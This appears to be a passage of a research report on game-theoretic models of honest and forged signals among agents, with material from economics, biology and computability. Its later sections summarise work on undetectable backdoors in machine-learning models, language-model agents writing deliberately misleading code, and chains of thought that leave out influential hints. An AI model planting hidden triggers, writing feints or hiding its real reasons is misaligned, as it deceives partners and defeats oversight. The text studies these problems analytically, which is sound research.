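The forging cost appears in the formula for how often honest agents inspect, but not in the formula for the share of mimics:

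| Forging cost | Partners that honest agents inspect | Share of mimics | Honest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 1.0 | 9% | 10% | 1.5 |
| More than 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8 |

A higher forging cost makes mimicry less profitable at any given inspection rate, so honest agents can inspect less often without giving mimics an advantage. The share of mimics stays at 10%, because honest agents are indifferent about inspecting only at that share. Once forging costs more than 1.2, mimicry loses even against partners that never inspect, and the equilibrium with mimics disappears. Raising the forging cost from 0.1 to 1.1 therefore doesn't help honest agents in this model, but raising it from 1.1 to 1.3 removes the mimics.

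Lowering the inspection cost s or making inspection more accurate reduces the balancing share of mimics. If s falls from 0.08 to 0.04, the share falls to 5% and honest agents earn 1.65. If s stays at 0.08 but inspections catch every forgery, the share is 8% and honest agents earn 1.56.

With these costs, the balance exists only if inspection has a detection rate of at least about 45%. Below that, mimics at the balancing share earn more than honest agents even if every honest agent inspects every partner.

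### The same pattern in other games

Economists and political scientists have long studied a similar problem in inspection games, where one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that the simplest version has a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise, so some violations always go unpunished.

In this equilibrium, the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a criminal. If an inspection costs 1 and the reward is 4, a quarter of citizens commit crimes, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only reduces how often inspectors need to check. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) call this the central paradox of law enforcement. In the forging model, k has the same role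 as the penalty.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) found a related pattern in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* when one player can pay to simulate an AI agent. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and may let a company's AI manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including all of Alice's savings. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI's code and find out what it will do.

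In the equilibrium with trust, the company makes its AI defect 7% of the time, and Alice pays for the simulation five times out of six. The defection rate equals the price of the simulation, $7,000, divided by the $100,000 it could save her. If the price doubled to $14,000, the AI would defect 14% of the time, and Alice would simulate just as often. In the forging model, a higher inspection cost also mainly changes the share of mimics, but it raises the inspection rate slightly because mimics then meet fewer honest agents.

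*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) mentions that an agent that wants trust could make itself easier to inspect, or even subsidise the simulation. In Alice's case, the company gains from bringing the price of simulation below $20,000, because above that Alice does better to walk away. At any price up to $20,000, the company earns the same $25,000 from the trusting equilibrium, so Alice receives all the benefit of any further reduction.

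Honest agents in the forging model have a similar problem. If one makes its display cheaper to inspect, its partners save money but treat it no differently. All honest agents would benefit if everyone did this, so they might agree to reject any display that is too hard to check.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that Alice simulates the AI she will actually deal with. They list fake source code among the limitations of their approach, along with the possibility that the company changes the code after sharing it.

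### Whether a population would reach the balance

When 10% of the population are mimics and the inspection rate is 51%, no agent gains by changing what it does. However, a population might not reach this point or stay there.

Suppose the share of mimics rises to 15% while honest agents still inspect 51% of their partners. Honest agents then average 1.37 and mimics 1.41, because the extra mimics harm honest agents more than they harm one another. If agents gradually copy whatever earns more, mimicry keeps spreading until honest agents inspect enough to reverse it. By then they are inspecting more than the balance requires, so the share of mimics falls below its balanced level. Under the usual equations for this kind of copying, the swings grow over time. The example based on Frank's theory avoided this by assuming that honest agents always know the current share of mimics and adjust at once.

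Ishikawa and Fontanari found that when the population is very large, crime and inspection rates in their own game cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely. The average crime rate over each cycle equals the equilibrium rate, so the penalty still doesn't affect it. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour among citizens and one among inspectors.

They simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, running each setting 100,000 times. For a fixed gain from crime, crime nearly always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain. Penalties in between were the least effective. A penalty that has no effect on the equilibrium can therefore still affect the final outcome, by changing how close the swings come to eliminating crime. The same might be true of the forging cost. But their inspectors are a separate group from the citizens, and their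 agents only copy one another, so a behaviour that has died out can never return.

A large enough swing toward mimics could end cooperation. When mimics make up a share m of the population, an honest agent that trusts every display earns 1.8 − 3m, which is less than an opaque agent earns once m exceeds 60%. An honest agent that always inspects earns 1.72 − 2.2m and does better than an opaque agent until m reaches about 78%. If honest agents then become opaque, mimics have nobody left to exploit and forging still reduces their earnings, so they do better by becoming opaque too.

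Everyone then earns 0, and the first agent to become legible again would lose c and find no one to cooperate with. Alice's game also has such an equilibrium, in which the company's AI would probably defect and Alice walks away without simulating it.

### Reusing a forgery

So far, each mimic has incurred a cost k at every encounter. Many forgeries instead have a single large cost K, after which the mimic can reuse them. If the mimic uses a forgery n times, the cost per encounter is K/n.

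With c = 0.2 and no detection, the threshold is 1.2 per encounter. If a mimic uses a forgery that costs 120 ten times, the cost is 12 per encounter, ten times the threshold. After 100 encounters, the cost has fallen to 1.2 each and no longer deters anyone, and after 1,000 it is 0.12. If several mimics share the forgery, all their encounters count towards the 100.

To judge whether an attack is worth its price, we therefore need to estimate how often the attacker can reuse it. An attacker can reuse a stolen attestation key, for example, until others stop trusting it. Honest agents can also spread the cost of becoming legible over many encounters. But even if legibility is free, forging must cost more than one point per encounter when forgeries are never detected, so the total cost required grows with every use.

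A display that works only once would prevent some reuse. Remote attestation uses a random number for this purpose, but someone with a stolen key can still sign a new statement for each new number.

Honest agents could instead make sure that exposure ends the forgery. Suppose that inspection is free again and that any agent who detects a forgery warns all the others, who reject it from then on. The mimic has to buy a new forgery each time an inspector exposes the old one, so it pays Kd per encounter on average. With c = 0.2, mimicry doesn't pay if K is greater than (1.2 − 3d)/d:

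| Detection rate | A new forgery must cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 117 |
| 5% | 21 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 30% | 1 |

With the warnings, a forging cost of 120 is enough to deter a mimic even if each inspection has only a 1% chance of exposing the forgery, however long the mimic plans to use it. Without them, the same detection rate would extend the deterrent only from 100 encounters to about 102. Shared records of known forgeries are therefore very useful, but only if honest agents can recognise a forgery when they see it again. A mimic that can easily alter its forgery after each exposure avoids most of the penalty.

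### Costly signalling and the cost of lying

Biologists have faced a similar question about why animals signal honestly when they could gain by lying. In 1975, Amotz Zahavi proposed in his handicap principle that signals are reliable because they are costly. In this view, a peacock's large tail shows that he is healthy enough to survive with it. Many biologists accepted the idea after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that seemed to confirm it.

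In the forging model, honest agents can't earn trust by giving up points to be legible, as the handicap principle might suggest, if mimics give up the same amount. Suppose that any agent must destroy 1.2 points to show a display, genuine or forged. Among honest agents who don't detect forgeries, an honest agent then earns 0.8 points and a mimic earns 1.8. For honesty to be worthwhile, forging must use up at least one point more than being legible does, and raising both amounts equally doesn't change the difference between them.

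Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved a more general version of this point. Honest signals can cost little or nothing, even when the two sides' interests conflict, as long as dishonest signals are costly enough. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true quality at no cost, but signalling a higher quality kills it, so every animal signals its true quality. They showed that the cost doesn't have to jump so suddenly, but it must rise steeply when an animal starts to exaggerate.

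A sound proof of execution puts the forger in nearly the same position as in this example, but the honest agent's position is less similar because genuine proofs take so much computing. A method that needed less computing and was just as hard to forge would work better, since the amount of computing isn't what makes the proof trustworthy.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, extended the result to a broad class of signalling models. The cost to honest signallers doesn't determine whether honesty is stable, and it can even be negative. In the forging model, suppose a company that publishes its code receives free bug fixes worth 0.3 more per encounter than its expenses. Then c is −0.3, and forging has to cost only 0.7 to deter mimics without any detection.

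Számadó and colleagues conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. *The Handicap Principle*, an earlier critique, argues that Grafen's equations describe how costs change as a signal grows stronger and don't support his claims about total cost. An experiment with human participants, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested whether a cost to high-quality signallers could by itself make signals honest, or whether honesty depended on high- and low-quality signallers facing different trade-offs. The result favoured the second explanation.

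Honest signals can still harm the sender in practice. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of a nestling that calls for food. If the noise attracts predators, the danger may be the same for a hungry chick and a well-fed one, so honest calls will be dangerous too.

A signal that costs honest agents and liars the same can still separate them if liars benefit less from being believed. *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment* (Quillien, 2020) models agents that can send each other a costly gift before deciding whether to stay in a partnership. An agent that plans to leave gains nothing if its partner stays, so it has no reason to send a gift. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to cooperators and defectors alike. A cooperator gets 2 instead of −1, and a defector gets 3 instead of 0. A gift that costs both types the same therefore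 can't show which one is honest.

### Making liars pay after inspection

Copying a program's text takes almost no effort, so the deterrent to lying about it usually has to come from other agents. Lachmann and colleagues give the example of the male sparrow, whose black bib signals fighting ability. The bib takes little effort to grow, but other sparrows can test a rival by approaching or fighting him, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals will use low-effort signals for claims that others can check, and burdensome ones for claims that others can't check when interests conflict.

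Punishing dishonest signals has an advantage over relying on signals that are hard to produce. Signallers benefit from finding easier ways to produce a signal, which can eventually make it useless, but they have less control over how other agents punish them. Agents also only need to punish lies that help the liar. A car buyer will be angry if the dealer claims that a car does 30 miles per gallon when it does 20, but probably not if the dealer claims that it does 10. Similarly, inspectors don't need to punish an agent that shows a less cooperative program than the one it runs.

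In the forging model, a fine for each exposed forgery has the same effect as the loss of a forgery that cost the same amount. If forging is free and inspectors detect 10% of forgeries, the fine must be more than 9. But inspectors that make mistakes will also fine honest agents, a problem that Lachmann and colleagues describe for sparrows that misread one another's bibs. The fine then has to be larger, because false alarms also make honesty less profitable:

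| False alarms | Fine must exceed | Honest payoff at that fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1.80 |
| 2% | 11.8 | 1.53 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.70 |
| 7% | 34.7 | −0.77 |

If 7% of inspections produce false alarms, a fine large enough to deter mimics makes honest agents worse off than opaque ones. At 10%, inspectors fine honest agents as often as mimics, and no fine can make honesty worthwhile.

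## Whether detectors keep pace with mimics

In the forging model, each inspection had a fixed chance of exposing a counterfeit. In practice that chance changes, because mimics search for displays that pass inspection while honest agents search for new ways to recognise one another. Economists and biologists have studied this contest mostly with signals much simpler than programs, such as a badge, a colour or a word.

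### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, showed how cooperators could gain a foothold in a population where everyone defects. He imagined a mutant with a free signal that nobody else uses, the "secret handshake". The mutant cooperates with partners that give the signal and defects against everyone else. With the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma table, the process goes like this:

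1. Everyone defects and gets 0.
2. A few handshakers appear. They lose nothing against ordinary defectors and get 2 whenever they meet one another, so they spread through the population.
3. A mimic appears that gives the handshake and then defects. Handshakers can't tell it from their own kind, so mimics earn one point more than handshakers whatever the mixture, and they take over.
4. Everyone defects again. The old handshake no longer tells anyone anything, but a mutant with a new handshake can restart the process.

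Robson concluded that cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can arise this way for a time but can't last. His argument is stronger for games like the one with the two farmers and the dam. Suppose all farmers stay home because each expects the others to. Handshakers stay home when paired with outsiders but turn up when paired with each other. A mimic that gives the handshake and then stays home only misses out on the dam, so mimicry never spreads.

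The argument also requires an unused signal to serve as the new handshake. Heller and Mohlin, in *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), cite earlier work showing that the argument fails if the existing population already uses every possible signal. If defectors send all signals at random, honest newcomers have no signal of their own.

*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes a similar cycle with one more step. After "defective handshakers" have ended cooperation, defectors that don't use the handshake can return the population to its starting point. But agents in this model also see some of their partner's past actions, and a mimic can't acquire a history of cooperating as easily as it can copy a handshake. If agents see at least two past actions, and defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, cooperation becomes the only stable result.

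### How long cooperation lasts

Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001), in *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, modelled the imitators explicitly and studied the resulting cycle. They found that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become extremely rare. In an earlier version (1999), they put that fraction at one half.

A rough calculation shows why the timing of mutations matters. When mutations are rare, a successful newcomer takes over quickly compared with the wait for the next one. If a cooperative population waits on average T₁ for a mimic, and a defecting population waits T₂ for a new handshake, cooperation fills about T₁/(T₁ + T₂) of the time:

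| Wait for a mimic | Wait for a new handshake | Time spent cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 17% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 50 | 200 | 20% |

The expected share is therefore one half if mimics and new handshakes take equally long to appear. Honest agents can raise it by making their handshake slower to copy or by replacing it sooner after it fails.

In Wiseman and Yilankaya's simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. It was generally more common when mutual cooperation yielded much more than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator yielded only a little extra. In some cases, however, a higher payoff from cheating increased cooperation.

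Making the signal costly doesn't end the cycle either. According to *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), a costly signal spreads when it brings cooperation, but its success attracts exploiters until the signal stops working. The paper also describes an earlier model in which signals and partial cooperation evolved together in a continuing "signaling war".

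### False beards

The green-beard gene, to which Howard compared his programs, raises the same problem in biology. W. D. Hamilton proposed the idea in 1964, and Richard Dawkins named it in 1976. Many biologists doubted that one gene could produce the beard, the ability to recognise it in others and generosity towards those who have it. If separate genes produce these traits, individuals with the beard but not the generosity can easily arise and spread, as the mimic does among handshakers.

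Vincent Jansen and Minus van Baalen modelled this contest in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (2006), where beards come in many colours and altruists help neighbours whose beards match their own. They found that altruism disappears if offspring always inherit colour and altruism together, but can persist if separate genes control the two and are loosely linked.

This is roughly because no colour stays reliable for long. Once altruists with green beards become common, cheats with green beards exploit them. If altruism can pass to bearers of another colour, a new cluster of altruists can grow while the green one declines. Many colours then coexist, each at a different stage of the handshake cycle.

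Local interaction matters because it makes a rare colour a good sign of kinship. If a population has 20 equally common colours, a random stranger matches an altruist's beard 5% of the time, compared with 50% if there are two. Neighbours who share a colour because of common descent are also likely to share the gene for altruism. The result therefore needs many colours, a loose link between colour and behaviour, and at least a weak tendency for relatives to live near one another. Agents that deal with random strangers across a large network don't meet the last condition.

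*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) also finds a benefit from local structure, in a model where signaling intentions doesn't reduce an agent's payoff. Agents can choose to cooperate only with partners that signal cooperation, but the deliberation this requires lowers their payoff. If the reduction is large enough, these conditional strategies disappear, leaving unconditional cooperators and defectors.

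### Beards that are hard to fake

Biologists have since found genes that work much like green beards. One is csA, in the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When food runs out, the mould's single cells gather into a fruiting body, where some die to form the stalk and others become spores. The csA gene produces a protein on the cell's surface that sticks to the same protein on other cells. In 2003, David Queller and colleagues mixed normal cells with cells that lacked the gene. On soil, many of the cells without it failed to join the others, and 82% of the spores came from normal cells.

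A cell can't fake this beard by looking sticky, because other cells respond only to actual sticking, which is both the signal and the behaviour it advertises. But on a surface that was easier to cling to, cells without the gene joined anyway, and normal cells ended up in the stalk more often. A mutant could also stick properly and still avoid its share of the stalk, because the protein guarantees only that a cell sticks.

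The reliability of the fire ants' green beard depends more on how the genes are inherited. Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported in 1998 that in colonies with several queens, workers with a particular version of the Gp-9 gene kill queens that lack it. The workers recognise these queens by smell. A queen that had the right smell without the gene would presumably survive, but such queens are rare because the relevant genes lie on a stretch of chromosome that offspring usually inherit whole. This safeguard is weaker than the slime mould's, since one unusual mutation could separate the smell from the gene.

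### Why mimics do worse as they become common

A Batesian mimic is a harmless species that deceives predators by copying a dangerous species' warning signal, as a hoverfly does with a wasp's stripes. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, by Casey, Massey and Mishra, contrasts this with Müllerian mimicry, in which two dangerous species share an honest warning. In their simulations, Batesian mimics destabilised these shared warnings and set off a coevolutionary chase.

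The stripes protect hoverflies only while birds avoid striped insects. Suppose that a bird gains 1 from eating a hoverfly and loses 4 from attacking a wasp. If a share m of striped insects are hoverflies, the average gain from an attack is m − 4(1 − m), which is positive when m exceeds 80%. Birds then attack anything striped. The stripes make a hoverfly easier to find without protecting it, so it does worse than a plain one. This also harms the wasps, even though their stripes still accurately signal a sting.

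Wild predators seem to respond to how often the warning is true. David Pfennig and colleagues (2001) set out plasticine models of harmless snakes that resemble venomous coral snakes. Predators avoided the models in areas where coral snakes live, but not elsewhere.

Forged displays likewise lose their value once they are so common that honest agents ignore all displays. If agents can inspect, they start inspecting much earlier, when mimics reach the balancing share in the forging model.

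As in Frank's model, this limits mimics but doesn't remove them. A more valuable signal can also allow more mimics to persist. If a bird lost 9 instead of 4 by attacking a wasp, birds would avoid stripes until hoverflies made up 90% of striped insects. Likewise, partners tolerate more counterfeits when they stand to gain more from cooperation.

### Cooperation without many cooperators

Counting how often agents cooperate may not reveal how many are mimics. Goodman (2023), in *The problem of opportunity*, ran three simulations of 100 agents that played the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. In the simplest, cooperators always recognised and punished defectors. A punished defector lost 0.4, twice what it could gain by cheating, and cooperation stayed close to 100%.

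Goodman then gave each agent two scores between 0 and 1 for how well it can pose as a cooperator (mimicry) and how well it can detect others posing (sensitivity). A mimic cheats only if its mimicry score is more than twice its partner's sensitivity score. Otherwise it cooperates to avoid punishment. Over 100,000 generations, the median cooperation rate was 82%, even though agents disposed to defect usually outnumbered those disposed to cooperate.

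In the last simulation, some mimics could cheat without being detected or punished whenever their mimicry score exceeded their partner's sensitivity. Soon after this ability appeared, nearly all of the population had it, and almost all agents were mimics disposed to defect. Median cooperation was still 60%, because these mimics continued to cooperate with partners who were likely to catch them.

A company that sees its partners' agents cooperate 82% of the time might therefore have good detectors and few honest partners. If it relaxed its inspections because they seemed unnecessary, cooperation could fall sharply.

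Goodman's agents have no reputations, can't choose their partners and give up nothing to improve either score. These omissions mostly help the mimics. Goodman contrasts his result with a 1997 model by Daniel Nettle and Robin Dunbar, in which an increasingly complex signal and a good memory kept mimics from overwhelming the population.

Studies that Goodman cites suggest that people detect about two thirds of mimicked social signals, such as false laughter, lies and imitated accents. In the forging model, honest agents that inspect everyone need a detection rate above 40%, so a rate of two thirds would keep mimics out of a mostly honest population even if forging used no resources. But Goodman takes the figure as a sign of an arms race between mimicry and detection, so it may not hold against new kinds of mimic.

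### What Rice's theorem rules out

Agents that show programs may have an advantage over birds and people, because a program's text determines what it does. A perfect reader could therefore catch any mimic that runs the program it displays, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no perfect reader exists. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

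No test can determine for every program whether it will cooperate with CliqueBot. For any program q, we can write another program r that ignores its opponent, runs q, and returns C when q finishes. If q never finishes, r never returns anything, so r cooperates with CliqueBot exactly when q stops. A test for cooperation would therefore also determine whether q stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

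The theorem limits inspection less than it seems to, because it applies only to inspectors that must answer "yes" or "no" for every program. An inspector can also answer "can't tell" and refuse to deal with those programs. DupocBot already treats the hard cases this way, and CliqueBot avoids them because it only compares texts.

An inspector can also accept only programs written in a restricted language, such as one in which every loop has a fixed limit, so that every program is guaranteed to stop. An honest agent can choose to write its decision rule this way, but a mimic that does the same has to leave its defection where a reader can find it. The inspector will raise false alarms when it turns away honest agents whose work needs more complicated code, though honest agents can reduce these by making themselves easier to check.

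Refusal works less well when every useful agent is hard to check. A neural network that classifies loan applications performs a fixed number of steps, so it always stops, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an inspector from testing every input. But an application with 100 yes-or-no answers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, and checking them all at a billion tests per second would take about 40 trillion years, so any practical inspection needs a shortcut.

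### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

For some learned models, there is probably no such shortcut. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes the model approve any application the company has slightly altered using a secret key.

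The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the bank can examine. If the bank can only submit applications and see the answers, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient test will find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree. The proof relies on digital signatures and assumes that forging them takes an unrealistic amount of computing.

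If the bank can read the whole model and its training data, the guarantee covers only certain simple training methods. The company follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This doesn't show that a company could hide a backdoor this well in every kind of neural network, or that anyone has done so.

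In the report's terms, such a backdoor comes close to an undetectable deviation for any reader with realistic computing power, at least if the mimic can influence the inputs. The displayed model is also the one that runs, so attestation would correctly confirm it. The company could partly remedy this by proving that it trained the model as agreed, with random numbers that it couldn't choose alone. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this suits a customer who only needs computing power, not one who relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the model.

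### Catching the trigger when it appears

An inspector may sometimes need only to recognise a dangerous input when it arrives, rather than certify the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function and is then given a randomly chosen input as the trigger. The attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. The defender sees either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must work out which.

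The defender's main strategy is to learn the model's usual behaviour from other inputs. If a loan model approves everyone whose income exceeds some threshold, for example, the defender can estimate the threshold from a thousand sample decisions and flag an approval that doesn't fit it. This works when the model belongs to a family simple enough to learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues show that, under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the family of all programs of moderate size. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, fall in between. They allow a fast defence when all inputs are equally likely, even though learning them seems harder than defending them.

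These positive results require a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose the trigger could hide too easily. They don't cover a mimic that plans to defect on its single most valuable deal, because that mimic chooses its own trigger.

Detection also depends on how the hidden behaviour got into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. If training can pick up the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the full model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule to similar accuracy. So a rule planted through labels can't be both easy to install and impossible to reconstruct. This limit doesn't apply to the 2022 result, which uses the randomness of training instead.

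Kaneko assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, and notes that an attacker can make them hard to get. A mimic that has never defected gives its partners no such examples. The result is more useful after a betrayal, when investigators have records of what triggered it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a user might neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by some n.

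Suppose a program does arithmetic modulo n = 100, and somebody has planted a wrong answer to 5 + 9. The user picks a random number, say 37, and asks the program for 5 + 37, which is 42, and for 9 − 37, which is 72 modulo 100. The user then asks for 42 + 72 and gets 14, the right answer, without submitting 5 + 9.

If the program is wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the procedure 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer gives the right result about 99% of the time.

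This works because addition has a structure that lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The paper extends the method to tasks where the true answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. These assumptions concern the task, so a dishonest developer can't break them by designing a clever model. But deciding whether to trust a business partner has no obvious structure of this kind.

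### Features that favour each side

Program text is the worst case for honest agents because mimics can copy it on sight. In the timing calculation, the wait for a mimic is then close to zero, and so is the share of time spent cooperating. Frequent changes to the text don't help if honest agents announce each new version publicly, since mimics read the same announcement. A signal that takes months to build, such as new hardware or a long public record of deals, gives honest agents more time before mimics can copy it. New signals favour honest agents only if those agents can easily agree on them, as a small group with a private channel might.

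Keeping the test secret helps inspectors for a while. Suppose an inspector has 20 equally good tests and picks one at random for each partner. Mimics share information, and once one of them fails a test, they all learn to pass it. The detection rate starts at 100% and falls by five percentage points with each test they learn. After 12 tests it is 40%, too low to keep out mimics that can forge without effort. The inspector has to invent tests faster than the mimics learn them, or avoid telling rejected partners which test they failed. Secrecy can also favour mimics, because the holder of a backdoor key has only one secret to keep, and cryptography may protect it even from an inspector who can read the whole model.

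Mimicry is much harder when the signal is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Examples are the slime mould's protein and CliqueBot's text, provided the text shown is the text that runs. Partners must also be able to predict what the mechanism will do, so a neural network's weights are a poor signal even when they are genuine.

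## Whether the displays of present AI systems match what runs

Someone who deals with an AI system today can usually look at the code it writes, the reasoning it states before it answers, or the model name its provider advertises and that model's test record. A mismatch between one of these displays and what produces the system's actions doesn't by itself make the system a mimic, because ordinary errors and careless training can also cause mismatches. Evidence of intent to mislead has to show that the false display served to change what somebody else did.

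### How well language models read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models as both readers and writers of programs. For the reading test, they built a benchmark, SPARC, from 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in Axelrod, a public Python library. The strategies average 76 lines of code. Each model read a strategy and predicted whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to get the right answers.

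A program's names and comments can reveal what it does, so the researchers also prepared two altered versions of each strategy that behave the same as the original. The masked version has no comments and uses uninformative class names. The obfuscated version also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with meaningless strings.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
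| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The better models lost little accuracy when the names were removed, which suggests that they followed the program's logic. Reasoning step by step nearly doubled Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code. Models did significantly worse on the 85 of 239 strategies that make random choices. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably read code better.

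Inspecting possible mimics is harder than the task in SPARC. The benchmark counts a strategy as cooperative even if it first defects in round eleven, or if it cooperates with unconditional cooperators but exploits everyone else. Meaningless names only deprive a reader of clues, whereas a mimic would choose misleading ones. SPARC also measures overall accuracy, which combines missed defectors with false alarms, although these errors have different effects on whether agents benefit from honesty.

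### Deceptive programs that run as written

For the writing test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents play open-source games, and every agent used the language model Kimi K2. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gets one point for any coin, but taking a coin of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose two points.

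Each pair of agents wrote new programs ten times. Before writing, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its own program could read the opponent's current code during play. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, and others to do so cooperatively and without deception. A third group was told that they were allowed to mislead, that the opponent would see their code, and that the code's logic or presentation could deceive.

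GPT-4o then classified the programs. The agents with permission to mislead tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote feints, which are programs designed mainly to mislead. The feints helped them little, since these agents didn't score substantially more than their opponents. Agents of every kind generally did best against the cooperative agents, but exploited them only moderately.

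In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to search one move ahead and disguise the search as a simple rule, using a decoy function and a misleading comment. The finished program contained neither, and the instructions for writing the code had forbidden comments anyway. The program carried out the search openly, under bland function names. GPT-4o saw both the plans and the programs, so its count of feints may include some deceptions that the opponent never encountered.

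The rules of these games guarantee that the submitted code is the code that runs, so no program in the study was a counterfeit display. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this perfect transparency among their study's limitations. The study is evidence that a language model will try to write misleading code when told that it may, but the intent came from the instructions, and agents without that permission rarely wrote feints. These games can't test whether a model would show false code if it could run something else.

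The researchers also estimated which kinds of agent would spread if more successful kinds became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were each stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mixture, as it does under Gauthier's condition.

The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first round of writing, and much less after that. Only 9.9% of the later strategies showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program, so the agents were still adapting to each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler, and most agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Relying on past moves works only when the same agents meet again.

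A smaller experiment bears on CliqueBot's main weakness, its need for an exact copy. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs whose instructions were to cooperate with similar code. The two authors in each pair had no chance to agree on a text beforehand, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves across ten matches of 20 rounds. After a round in which both programs cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Accepting similar code makes cooperation less brittle, but it also lets in a wider range of imitations, which the experiment did not test because no author was trying to fake a resemblance.

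### The hint test of stated reasoning

Researchers can't read a language model's reasons directly, so they often test its explanations by changing something in the prompt that is likely to affect its answer. In a hint test, the model answers a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer B. If the model switches from C to B, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint. If it only gives other arguments for B, it has left out something that probably changed the answer.

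Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the test has to account for switches that happen by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 30 questions, but would have made 10 of those switches without the hint. The hint then caused about 20 of them. If the reasoning mentions the hint 10 of those times, that is a third of all switches, but possibly half of the switches the hint caused.

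*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, made this kind of test well known in 2023. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises that paper and related work by Lanham and colleagues from the same year as showing that chains of thought often justify answers after the fact. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, and found that these models rarely mentioned the hints that influenced them.

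The results vary with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The same review cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison used only one type of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. A single faithfulness score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will explain a different decision.

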